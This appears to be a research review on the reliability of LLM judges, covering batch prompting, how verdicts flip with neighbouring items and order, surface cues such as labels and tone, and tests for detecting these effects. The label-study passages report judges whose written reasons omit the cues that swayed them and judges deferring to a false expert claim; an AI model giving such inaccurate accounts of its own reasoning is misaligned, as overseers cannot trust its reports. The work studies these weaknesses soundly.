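Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, proposed putting several questions into one prompt to save money. They tested OpenAI's Codex, an early model, on ten datasets of common-sense, arithmetic and language questions. Six questions per prompt cut the cost per question to about a fifth. Accuracy rose on four datasets and fell on six, by at most 4.0 percentage points. But they used the best batch size for each dataset, which makes the method look more accurate. When they varied the batch size on five datasets, accuracy usually fell as batches grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions on four of the five.

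Judging translations in batches went much worse. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) had judges find and classify the errors in each translation. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.613 with one translation per call to 0.340 with two. (The abstract attributes this drop to batches of four.) With 16 per call, the correlation was only 2% of its original value. GPT-4o mini lost about a quarter of its correlation with two translations per call but stayed fairly stable with larger batches. Batching may have done so much damage here because a list of classified errors is a much longer reply than one label.

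More recent work finds that larger batches are workable. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, raised the batch size from 1 to 64 for three Qwen3 models. Accuracy stayed roughly stable up to about 16 news articles or eight school-level maths problems per call, then fell sharply. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy. The models were classifying texts and solving problems rather than judging another model's work, but they also had to give a separate answer for each item.

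The most favourable results come from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), in which eight commercial models labelled 3,962 tweets about content moderation, for example as relevant or irrelevant, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per call, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets per call. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because many of their replies were unreadable. Pipal and colleagues consider 25 to 100 items per call safe for most current models.

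They also asked for several labels per tweet. With 25 tweets and ten labels each, one call returned 250 verdicts, yet every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one label per tweet. With 25 labels each, or 625 verdicts per call, seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, the researchers asked for only four labels but added background text until the prompt was as long as the one for 25 labels. All the models did about as well as with four labels and no added text, so for this task the drop came from asking for more labels rather than from prompt length alone.

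Tweets are short, though, and Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same shuffled order. They also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

### Same accuracy, different verdicts

A judge's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts right, and gets 80 right again after someone shuffles the items into new batches. It could have made the same 20 mistakes both times, but if it made 20 different ones, 40 verdicts have changed.

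*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how many verdicts change with the other items in the prompt. Its judges rated social-media comments for harm, graded students' short answers to science questions, and predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews, with 2,000 items per task. Each rating also yielded a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the student's answer was correct or the review deserved at least four stars. The judges were five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The judges always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

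Each judge rated all 2,000 items one at a time, and also rated them three times in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into new batches each time. The table shows the percentage of decisions that differed between two of these random divisions. The figure in brackets is the largest change from a trivial alteration, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction.

| Judge | Harm | Short answers | Star ratings |
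|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Granite | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |

Putting items in a new batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions on harm and short answers, 6.5 to 13.3 points more than the trivial alterations did. The number of decisions per batch can't explain this difference, because every batch contained 25 items.

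One student answer was "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which matches the reference answer. Qwen3-4B graded it as correct when the answer was alone in the prompt, as partially correct in two random batches and as correct in a third. In one of the batches that produced "partially correct", neither renaming the labels nor rewording the instruction changed the grade.

Measuring overall quality would hardly have revealed the changes. On harm and short answers, the judges' AUC against human labels differed between single-item and batched grading by only −0.033 to +0.010. AUC also doesn't measure strictness. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, but its AUC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A moderator who switched to batches would remove far fewer comments, and the AUC would not show it.

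Larger models were more consistent, but for four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, putting an item in a new batch still changed 6 to 15% of decisions on harm and short answers. That is 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than trivial alterations changed. These models are small by current standards. Xie and Alanwar's only evidence from a closed model comes from an earlier study of theirs, in which a system for moderating Chinese comments judged 16 comments per request. Judging each comment alone changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on two datasets, whereas repeating the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

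Star ratings were much more stable. The judges changed the number of stars for 16 to 21% of reviews, but usually not across the four-star line, so only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions changed. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum amount by which the effect of new batches had to exceed the effect of trivial alterations. All five judges met this minimum on short answers, but none did on star ratings. Xie and Alanwar therefore limit their conclusion to tasks with real ambiguity.

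The main design fixed the batch size at 25, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with size. In a smaller test, the researchers cut one division into batches of 5, 10 and 50 and compared the decisions with single-item grading. On harm and short answers, 9 to 16% of decisions differed when each call had five items, and this rose to 12 to 23% with fifty. Much of the disagreement therefore appears even in very small batches.

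### Separability and the flip rate

Xie and Alanwar call a judge separable if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt, their order, or the item's own position. Judging each item in its own prompt guarantees this, but the design of an ordinary language model doesn't guarantee it when items share a prompt.

For a judge that isn't separable, let p be the probability that it answers "yes" on a certain item in a randomly chosen batch. Two random batches disagree if the judge answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, which can happen in two ways:

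```
flip rate = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)
```

If a judge accepts an answer in 90% of batches, p is 0.9 and the flip rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so two random batches will disagree on that answer 18% of the time. The flip rate peaks at 50% when p is 0.5 and is zero only if the judge always gives the same verdict.

A dataset's flip rate is the average over its items, so a rate of about 15% could mean that every item has a p of about 0.92, or that 30% of the items are coin flips and the rest never change. The evidence from harm and short answers suggests that a large minority of items are unstable to some degree. Between 24.5% and 49.9% of items received at least one different verdict across six batches that varied in order or membership.

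A small part of the measured flip rate is numerical noise, because a graphics processor rounds slightly differently when it handles several prompts in parallel. When Xie and Alanwar ran the same prompts one at a time, 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on harm and short answers changed.

### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things for an item: the order of its neighbours, its own position (which Xie and Alanwar call its slot) and its membership, meaning which other items share the prompt. To separate them, the researchers changed some of these and kept the others. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on harm:

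| What changes | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Order and membership | 13.0% |
| Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Changing the other items, their order and the judged item's slot flips 14.9% of decisions. Reordering the same 25 items flips 12.8%, so changing which items are in the prompt adds 2.1 points. Changing everything except the slot flips 13.0%, so the slot adds 1.9 points. Nearly all of the remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the other items.

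Order also accounts for the most flips in the other four judges. On harm and short answers, its share is 62 to 80%, compared with 5 to 17% for slot and 0 to 14% for membership. A moderator who always groups the same comments together would therefore still see many decisions change if the comments were shuffled. The estimate for order is less certain than the estimate for membership because it includes numerical noise and relies on items in a few selected positions.

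### Why a small influence changes many decisions

The other items may have only a small influence and still change many decisions. Suppose the judge has an internal score for how harmful a comment is and flags the comment if the score is above a threshold. Xie and Alanwar call this score latent because they can't observe it directly. A small shift in the score can change the decision only if the comment is already close to the threshold.

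If the threshold is at the median, so that half the scores are above it, and the influence of the batch is small, the flip rate is approximately:

```
flip rate ≈ √(2D) / π
```

D is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the batch. If D is 1%, the flip rate is √0.02 / 3.14, or about 4.5%. If D is 10%, it is about 14.4%. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of D, so a tenfold increase in D only about triples it, but even a very small D produces a noticeable number of flips.

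Under the same kind of model, the loss of AUC is proportional to the variance caused by the batch, not to its square root. If a judge had an AUC of 0.80 without any influence from the batch, an influence that made up 10% of the variance among items with the same label would lower the AUC only to about 0.79, but it would change more than a tenth of the decisions.

The threshold model simplifies by assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the batch affects every item equally. It predicted most patterns in the experiment to within one percentage point. But when Xie and Alanwar compared fifteen batches, the share of items with at least one deviating verdict was 1.8 points higher than predicted, which suggests that some items are more sensitive to the batch than others.

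### Earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts

The other items could influence a verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the judge has already written about them. When the other items changed order, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in the first slot, which the judge decides on before writing any other verdict, compared with about 10 to 12% in the other slots that the researchers checked. The earlier verdicts may account for some of this difference.

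Xie and Alanwar tested this directly by editing single replies from the five smaller judges. They stopped a judge just before it wrote the verdict on a chosen item, altered part of the preceding text, and read off which verdict the judge would now give. For each task, they did this with 200 items, placing each one in the middle of a batch and then at the end. These are the results for harm and short answers:

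| Edit | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbouring texts replaced with those from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both replaced | 9–22% |

The texts and the earlier verdicts influence the judge about equally. Replacing both changed fewer decisions than the sum of the changes from replacing each alone. One reason may be that replacing only one leaves verdicts that don't match the texts, and this mismatch can itself change decisions. The separate figures may therefore overstate how much each matters in an ordinary batch.

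A verdict also depends on the content of the earlier verdicts. Lowering each of them by one level, where possible, changed 8 to 54% of decisions. Replacing them with the verdicts the judge gave when it graded the same items alone changed only 2 to 12%. The judge evidently uses its earlier verdicts as evidence about the next item, even though the prompt for short answers includes an instruction to grade each answer on its own.

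### What voting leaves

Majority voting is an obvious remedy for unstable verdicts. In *BatchPrompt* (2024), Lin and colleagues had a model judge the same batch in several orders and took the most common verdict on each item. This averages out the effects of order and slot, but it can't remove the effect of which items are in the batch, because those stay the same.

Xie and Alanwar tested this method with their five smaller judges on harm and short answers. They put every item into two random batches, took a vote across several orderings of each batch, and counted how often the two votes disagreed.

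| Orders in each vote | Share of the original flips that remains |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

For Qwen3-4B on harm, for example, the flip rate fell from 13.3% with one order to 6.9% with nine. Using nine orders took nine times as much compute but removed less than half of the flips.

The effect of membership only partly explains why flips remain after a vote over nine orders. A vote also converges slowly on items near the threshold. If a judge says "yes" in 55% of orders, a vote over nine orders will often produce a majority for "no". According to the threshold model, 42 to 45% of the flips would remain after nine orders even if membership had no effect. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting votes didn't help much, and 49 to 60% of the flips remained.

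Voting over entirely new batches also averages out the effect of which items share a batch. But the vote converges on the judge's usual verdict in batches, which may differ from its verdict on the item alone. To measure this difference, the researchers placed every item in fifteen random batches. Verdicts from a single batch disagreed with single-item grading on 10.9 to 19.8% of decisions, and the majority verdict across all fifteen still disagreed on 8.4 to 17.8%. By then, the judge had read each item and written a verdict on it fifteen times, so grading each item in its own call would have been cheaper unless the shared instructions were very long.

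Some of this disagreement comes from a change in strictness, as when Gemma-4 flagged fewer comments in batches. Xie and Alanwar corrected for this by adjusting the threshold so that batches produced as many "yes" decisions as single-item grading. Average disagreement across the judges and the two tasks fell only from 12.6% to 10.4%. Most of the changed verdicts therefore come from the batch's effect on individual items rather than from a change in overall strictness.

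### Flips and errors

A flip is not necessarily an error. If an item has a correct yes-or-no label, one of the two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the flip alone. The single-item verdict isn't always the better one. Where it differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of judge and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four.

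After the adjustment for strictness, a single-item verdict also differed from the majority of thirteen batches 10.4% of the time, about as often as one batch differed from the majority of thirteen others (11.0%). Single-item verdicts are therefore not a standard of accuracy, but judging items alone does prevent one student's answer from changing another's mark.

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) independently tested batching on a different task, deciding from titles and abstracts which studies to include in a research review. They had two models screen 6,642 studies from five software-engineering reviews, both one at a time and in batches of 20. Switching to batches changed 5.6 to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3 to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

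Batching can raise a judge's score even when most of the verdicts it changes become wrong. In one review, where only 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46. F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, the share of relevant studies found. Yet 85 decisions became wrong and only 29 became right. Llama added 101 studies, of which 29 were relevant and 72 were not, and it must also have dropped 13 relevant ones, for a net gain of 16 relevant studies. A reviewer might accept that trade, because people can discard irrelevant studies later.

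The direction of the changes also differed between reviews. Batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant, and lowered it by 25.3 points in the one where 53% were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a moderate share of every batch, but this remains a guess because only one review was balanced.

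This experiment compares single items with batches of 20, so the flips could come from the other items in the prompt or from the larger number of decisions per call. Hida and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so some flips could be random. That is unlikely for Llama, because adding a sentence about the share of relevant studies to its batched prompts changed none of its decisions. The same sentence changed 0.9 to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's batched decisions, so a good part of that model's flips may be ordinary instability.

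## Do overloaded judges rely on surface cues?

Surface cues such as labels, tone and padding can change an LLM judge's verdict even though they have no bearing on whether the work meets the criterion. There is little evidence, however, that they matter more when one call returns many verdicts. In their account of limited attention, Akinwande and colleagues propose that an overloaded judge checks only some of its criteria and uses surface cues to decide the rest. For this to be right, cues must also gain influence as the load rises.

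### What a judge reports checking

To find out whether criteria go unchecked, Akinwande and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 report which evidence it used and whether it had checked each criterion. The table shows the results for three PaperBench submissions, each judged on its whole list of criteria in one call. Coverage is the share of criteria that the judge reported checking.

| Submission | Criteria | Coverage | Over-rejection | Over-acceptance |
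|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on Topic | 116 | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| All-in-one | 174 | 16% | 74% | 0% |
| PINN | 45 | 27% | 88% | 0% |

(The PINN rubric has 1,963 leaves, but most are near copies of one another, so the researchers kept 45 distinct ones.)

The judge reported checking about 28 of the 174 criteria on All-in-one and 12 of the 45 on PINN. It accepted almost no unmet criteria on either submission, but it also rejected most of the met ones. On All-in-one, it reported checking every criterion when given one per call, so the share it reported checking fell as the calls grew. The number of criteria can't be the only reason it reported checking so few, because it reported checking all 116 on Stay on Topic, which has more than twice as many criteria as PINN.

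Coverage is also self-reported by the judge. On Stay on Topic, it reported checking every criterion, yet it rejected 29% of the met ones. Either it skipped some of those checks or it got them wrong, and the audit can't show which. On PINN, it left 73% of the criteria unchecked but rejected 88% of the met ones. If it was equally likely to check met and unmet criteria, it must have rejected more than half of the met criteria it reported checking, even if it also rejected all those it hadn't checked.

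All-in-one is also weak evidence because Sonnet agrees poorly with the experts there even when it judges one criterion at a time. The audit gives error rates only for the largest calls and doesn't show how many wrong rejections would disappear in smaller ones. It also doesn't compare errors on the criteria the judge reported checking with errors on the rest, which would be the most direct test of whether skipped checks cause the mistakes.

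### Labels that change verdicts

The evidence that cues can change verdicts is much stronger, but it comes from calls that return a single verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two judges 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. Each judge chose the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. The researchers added a sentence about each text, for example that it dated from 1950 or 2025, then swapped the two sentences without changing anything else.

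GPT-4o chose the first Reddit answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other answer 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in only 42%. The 30-point drop is net, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in its written reasons.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more labels. These are the shifts on the stories, in percentage points, towards the text with the first label in each column:

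| Judge | New, not old | Human, not LLM | Educated author, not uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Labels for the author's gender moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and labels for ethnicity also had small, mixed effects. With 100 pairs per test, shifts of this size could be due to chance.

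Some of the larger shifts are easier to defend than others. A judge that prefers a newer scientific explanation to one from 1950 isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the older one may well be out of date. A story's date is much weaker evidence of its quality. The two studies also overlap, since GPT-4o's figures are mostly the same in both. All the judges are old models by now.

Reading the judges' explanations was a poor way to tell whether a label had influenced their choices. On the stories, no judge mentioned the education label in more than 13% of its explanations, even though some judges' choices shifted by 65 or 74 points. On the Reddit answers, Qwen mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its explanations, although its choices hardly changed.

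### Cues and current judges

Newer models still respond to cues, but not to all the same ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve tests on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge again had to choose the better of two answers. The researchers sent each original prompt twice to see how many verdicts changed by chance, then sent versions with an added cue, such as an invented citation or an angry tone.

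The researchers subtract the percentage of verdicts that change by chance and call the remainder the excess. If 12% of verdicts change when the prompt contains a cue and 3% change when they send the original again, the excess is 9 points. In one test, they broke the better answer's reasoning, so the error there is to leave the verdict unchanged. Averaged over the tests, the median judge from 2026 reacted wrongly to 9.7 more prompts per 100 than chance would explain. GPT-4o's average was 8.7, so on this measure the newer judges are no more resistant than a judge from 2024.

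The effects varied widely between cues. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. No 2026 judge showed a clear bias towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred, or towards one from a supposedly famous model. But an emotional tone still had strong effects, and all five judges became less likely to choose the better answer when the researchers padded it.

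A cue can therefore make a judge stricter as well as more generous. The judges also tended to judge a better answer less favorably when it contained an invented citation, though some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been reasonable. The results for the emotional versions are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 Turbo may have made the answers less clear as well as angrier or sadder when it rewrote them. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites of equal clarity could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

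### Checking the evidence is no guarantee

A judge can follow a cue even after it has correctly checked the evidence, although the example here is a single case. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies judges that use tools to gather their own evidence, describes two runs in which a judge inspected a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge passed the migration in one run. In the other, the prompt also contained a false assessment from a supposed expert, and the judge deferred to it and failed the migration.

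Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, provide firmer evidence. Their judges reviewed answers that cited an internet standard and had to notice when a newer standard had replaced it. The prompt contained the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some conditions it also contained a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

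| Judge | Texts only | Texts and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record isn't strictly a surface cue, because an official record is normally good evidence. Overload can't explain why the judges followed it, because each judge reviewed only one short answer and could usually find the error without the record.

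In their replies, the judges did not object to most of the citations they missed, much as the judges in the label studies did not mention the labels in their reasons. The reply format may partly explain this. When Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other judges rarely or never did.

### Do cues matter more at a higher load?

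Akinwande and colleagues found that overloaded judges were more likely to accept unmet criteria when the work was presented favourably, and that judging smaller groups of criteria reduced this effect.

Load makes a cue stronger if the cue adds more errors in large calls than in small ones. A lower error rate in small groups isn't enough to show this, because smaller groups can reduce errors even without a cue. On the legal tasks, with no special presentation, Sonnet accepted 41.3% of the unmet criteria in holistic calls and 31.5% in groups of four. Suppose a cue raises over-acceptance from 40% to 60% in large calls and from 30% to 50% in small ones. Small calls are better with or without the cue, but the cue adds 20 points in both, so load hasn't made it stronger.

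None of the label studies can answer this question, because their judges gave only one verdict per call. Two other papers come close. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Curse of Knowledge* that rubrics and reference answers can introduce biases, which grow with task complexity. But complex tasks can differ from simple ones in subject, length and difficulty, and the researchers didn't vary the number of verdicts. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) isolated one kind of load by changing how they presented a reasoning problem while controlling for its difficulty. Harder presentations often lowered accuracy. However, their models solved problems rather than judging work, and the load came from the presentation, not the number of answers.

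Cues could plausibly still matter more at a high load, because they mostly change close calls. Lukassen and colleagues could measure this because they also tested decision models, which return probabilities. In all but two of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. If a long list lowers a judge's confidence in each verdict, more verdicts will be close calls, and the same cue should reverse more of them. This could happen even if the judge gives every criterion some attention.

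It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to LLM judges. The probabilities come from another kind of model, and nobody has shown that they fall as the number of verdicts per call rises. The two exceptions, an emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts, so a loss of confidence may matter less for those cues.

### Default answers

An overloaded judge might ignore surface cues and give the same default answer to every criterion it hasn't checked. On PaperBench, "unmet" would be a natural default, because the judge would have found no evidence that the criterion was met.

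The audit allows a rough test of this idea. Suppose the judge is right about every criterion it checks, rejects all the others, and checks met and unmet criteria equally often. Its over-rejection rate should then equal the share of criteria it left unchecked, and its over-acceptance rate should be zero.

| Submission | Over-rejection predicted | Over-rejection observed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on Topic | 0% | 29% |
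| All-in-one | 84% | 74% |
| PINN | 73% | 88% |

As predicted, over-rejection is much higher on the two submissions with low coverage, and over-acceptance there is close to zero. The individual rates differ from the prediction by 10 to 29 points, which isn't surprising because the rule assumes perfect checking and honest reports. Surface cues aren't needed to explain the pattern, but they could also produce it. For example, untidy code might have made a whole submission look unfinished, so the judge rejected every criterion it hadn't checked. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't change how the submissions looked.

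A single default can't explain all the errors that judges make with long lists. Without any special presentation, Sonnet's holistic calls on the legal tasks rejected only 1.6% of the met criteria but accepted 41.3% of the unmet ones, which is the opposite of its behaviour in the audit.

The default could vary with the task. A finished legal document probably contains most of what its rubric asks for, so "met" is a sensible guess, whereas an attempt to replicate a research paper may well be incomplete. The cues could vary too, since a fluent legal document looks more competent than a half-finished repository. If they can vary by task, either explanation fits errors in both directions. Much of Sonnet's leniency on the legal tasks also has little to do with load, because its over-acceptance rate was still 31.5% in groups of four.

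A judge that gives every unchecked criterion the same default verdict shifts scores in one direction, while a judge that relies on a surface cue can also change the ranking. Suppose two submissions each meet 80 of 100 criteria, and the judge correctly checks a representative 40, finding 32 met in each submission. If it rejects the other 60 by default, both score 32%, which is far too low but equal. If it instead passes unchecked criteria whenever the documentation looks polished, a polished submission scores 92% and a plain one 32%, although they are equally good.

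Shah and colleagues used matched controls to distinguish a real check from default rejection. They paired each answer containing an outdated citation with the same answer dated before the newer standard existed, when the citation was still correct. A judge that objects to every old standard would catch the outdated citation but wrongly reject the matched control. An open 32-billion-parameter model did almost exactly this in a pilot, whereas the four judges in the main test accepted nearly all the controls. The audit of overloaded judges had no comparable control. Until an experiment varies both the cue and the load, default rejection is the simpler explanation for the audit's errors.

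## How can an evaluation detect these effects?

Four tests can show whether these effects occur with a particular judge. A load sweep measures whether accuracy falls as calls get larger. A flip test, which doesn't need reference labels, measures whether verdicts change. If either shows a problem, a position test and a cue test can help explain it.

### Load sweep

A load sweep needs work that people have already graded. Suppose a researcher has expert labels for ten contracts with 64 criteria each. The judge decides all 640 criteria one at a time, then again in groups of 4, 16 and 64, with the whole contract in every call. Because every group size covers the same criteria, a difference in accuracy can't come from one size getting easier criteria, as may have happened in the PaperBench sweep. The instructions and the token allowance per verdict should also stay the same, since having too few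 tokens for reasoning can lower accuracy.

It is best to assign criteria to groups at random and to repeat the sweep with new groups. Akinwande and colleagues assigned criteria to calls in rotation for their load sweeps, but cut the rubric into consecutive blocks for other grading experiments. Consecutive blocks tend to keep related criteria together, because rubrics usually list them side by side. Keeping them together could help a judge, because it has to find the relevant passage only once, or it could make the judge more likely to give them all the same verdict. If the grouping method changes along with the group size, the sweep can't separate their effects.

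The results should include over-acceptance and over-rejection as well as kappa, because smaller groups can reduce one kind of error and increase the other. This happened when Sonnet 4.6 graded a sample of 65 legal documents:

| Criteria per call | Over-acceptance | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| Four | 31.5% | 8.8% |

Judging criteria in groups of four instead of the whole rubric in one call corrected about 10 of every 100 verdicts on unmet criteria but made about 7 of every 100 verdicts on met criteria wrong. At these rates, the smaller groups reduce total errors only if more than about 42% of the criteria are unmet. For work that meets 80% of its criteria, the judge would make about 13 errors per 100 verdicts in groups of four and fewer than 10 with the whole rubric in one call.

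A sweep also needs more labels than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that single-verdict calls correct 18 of a holistic call's mistakes on 116 criteria but introduce 8 new ones. The 10 additional correct verdicts raise accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 17 points, even if the verdicts are independent.

### Flip test

The flip test compares each verdict from a large call with the verdict the judge gives when it decides on the same criterion or item alone. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ. For yes-or-no verdicts, the accuracy of the two modes can't differ by more than the flip rate, whatever the correct answers are. With a flip rate of 2%, large calls lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, but with a rate of 20%, they could lower or raise it by up to 20 points or leave it unchanged.

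Some verdicts would change even if the grouping of items had no effect, so the researcher has to measure how many. Xie and Alanwar did this with three alterations that should make no difference. They renamed the items' labels (from "c0" to "m0", for example), reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel. If the judge runs on a company's servers, the nearest equivalent of the last alteration is to send the same prompts again. Xie and Alanwar then subtracted the largest of the three resulting flip rates from the flip rate between two random groupings of the same size. Subtracting all three would remove too much, because the same unstable verdicts may change each time. Subtracting the largest rate also works when the comparison is with single-verdict calls.

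The baseline rate at which decisions change when the instruction is reworded can depend on whether the researcher measures it in single-verdict or large calls. When Qwen3-8B graded short answers, rewording changed 8.3% of its decisions in single-item calls and 4.6% in batches of 25. Its batched and single-item decisions differed on 15.0% of the answers, so batching appears to add 6.7 percentage points over the single-item baseline or 10.4 over the batched one. The larger baseline gives the more cautious estimate of batching's effect.

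Repeating identical calls is worthwhile even if the judge's temperature, the setting that controls random variation, is zero. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges and ran only Luna at a higher temperature, yet DeepSeek changed almost as many verdicts as Luna when they repeated the calls. They did this for only 106 of the 1,021 pieces of work, so this baseline can be measured on a small sample.

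It helps to compare two random groupings of the same size with each other, and to compare large calls with single-verdict calls. Any flips between the two groupings beyond the baseline come from which criteria or items share a call and from their order. If large calls differ from single-verdict calls much more than from each other, the cause is probably something all large calls have in common, such as the load or a change in strictness.

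The flip test identifies verdicts that differ between the two modes, but experts need to label those items to determine which verdict is right. They don't need to label the rest, because verdicts that agree add equally to the accuracy of each mode. Suppose 120 of 1,000 verdicts changed, and the single-verdict call was right on 75 of them and the large call on the other 45. The single-verdict call would then be more accurate by 30 verdicts in 1,000, or three percentage points. The experts should not see the judge's verdicts while they label. The 120 labels measure only the difference in accuracy between the modes, not the overall accuracy of either.

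### Position test

The position test checks whether a criterion's place in the list affects its verdict. The researcher has to reorder the criteria, because rubric authors may put the easiest or most essential ones first, and plotting the share of "met" verdicts by position in the original order can therefore mislead.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, moved the first criterion to the end of the list again and again, until every criterion had occupied every position, and then did the same with the list reversed. Four criteria give eight orders:

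```
A B C D     D C B A
B C D A     C B A D
C D A B     B A D C
D A B C     A D C B
```

Each criterion appears twice in every position, so differences in difficulty between criteria can't produce a difference between positions. The reversed orders matter because rotation alone leaves most neighbours unchanged. In the left column, B immediately follows A unless B comes first.

Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria shifted the scores that six open-weight judges gave to stories and news summaries. They checked this with a Friedman test, which compares scores within each story or article, so differences in quality between texts don't affect the result.

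Full rotation is impractical for long rubrics, since 116 criteria would need 232 orders. An alternative with fewer orders shifts the list by a fifth of its length each time, so that five orders put every criterion once in each fifth. Random orders are another option.

The order of the score levels within a criterion can matter too. Xu and colleagues rotated five levels so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time, but Gemma-3-27B chose the last one 31.4% of the time on the summaries, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first one 27.8% of the time.

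Zhang and colleagues compared batched with independent verdicts in each part of the rubric, which needs only one extra set of verdicts and no rotation of the criteria. But the kinds of criteria that rubric writers put first may react differently to batching, and only rotation can separate that difference from an effect of position.

If the acceptance rate changes towards the end of the list, the judge may be running out of capacity. If only the first position differs from the rest, earlier verdicts may be influencing later ones. A flat line is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because a judge would also produce one if it skipped criteria at random or if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections balanced at every position. If labels exist, plotting the two error rates separately would reveal balanced errors and might reveal random skipping.

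### Cue test

The cue test checks whether an irrelevant cue has more influence in large calls. The researcher judges the same work with and without the cue, once with few criteria per call and once with many. The cue could be a sentence stating that a prestigious firm produced the work. These invented numbers show the share of unmet criteria that a judge accepts:

| Criteria per call | Without the cue | With the cue | Effect of the cue |
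|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| 64 | 12% | 24% | 12 points |

The cue adds 2 points in small calls and 12 in large ones, so the higher load increases the cue's effect by 10 points. Statisticians call this difference of differences an interaction. Comparing only the two conditions with the cue would overstate it as 12 points, because that comparison includes the 2 points that the load adds without the cue.

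Measuring an interaction takes a lot of data because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four error rates. With 200 unmet criteria in each condition, the 95% interval for a 10-point interaction would run from about 0 to 20 points, assuming the verdicts are independent.

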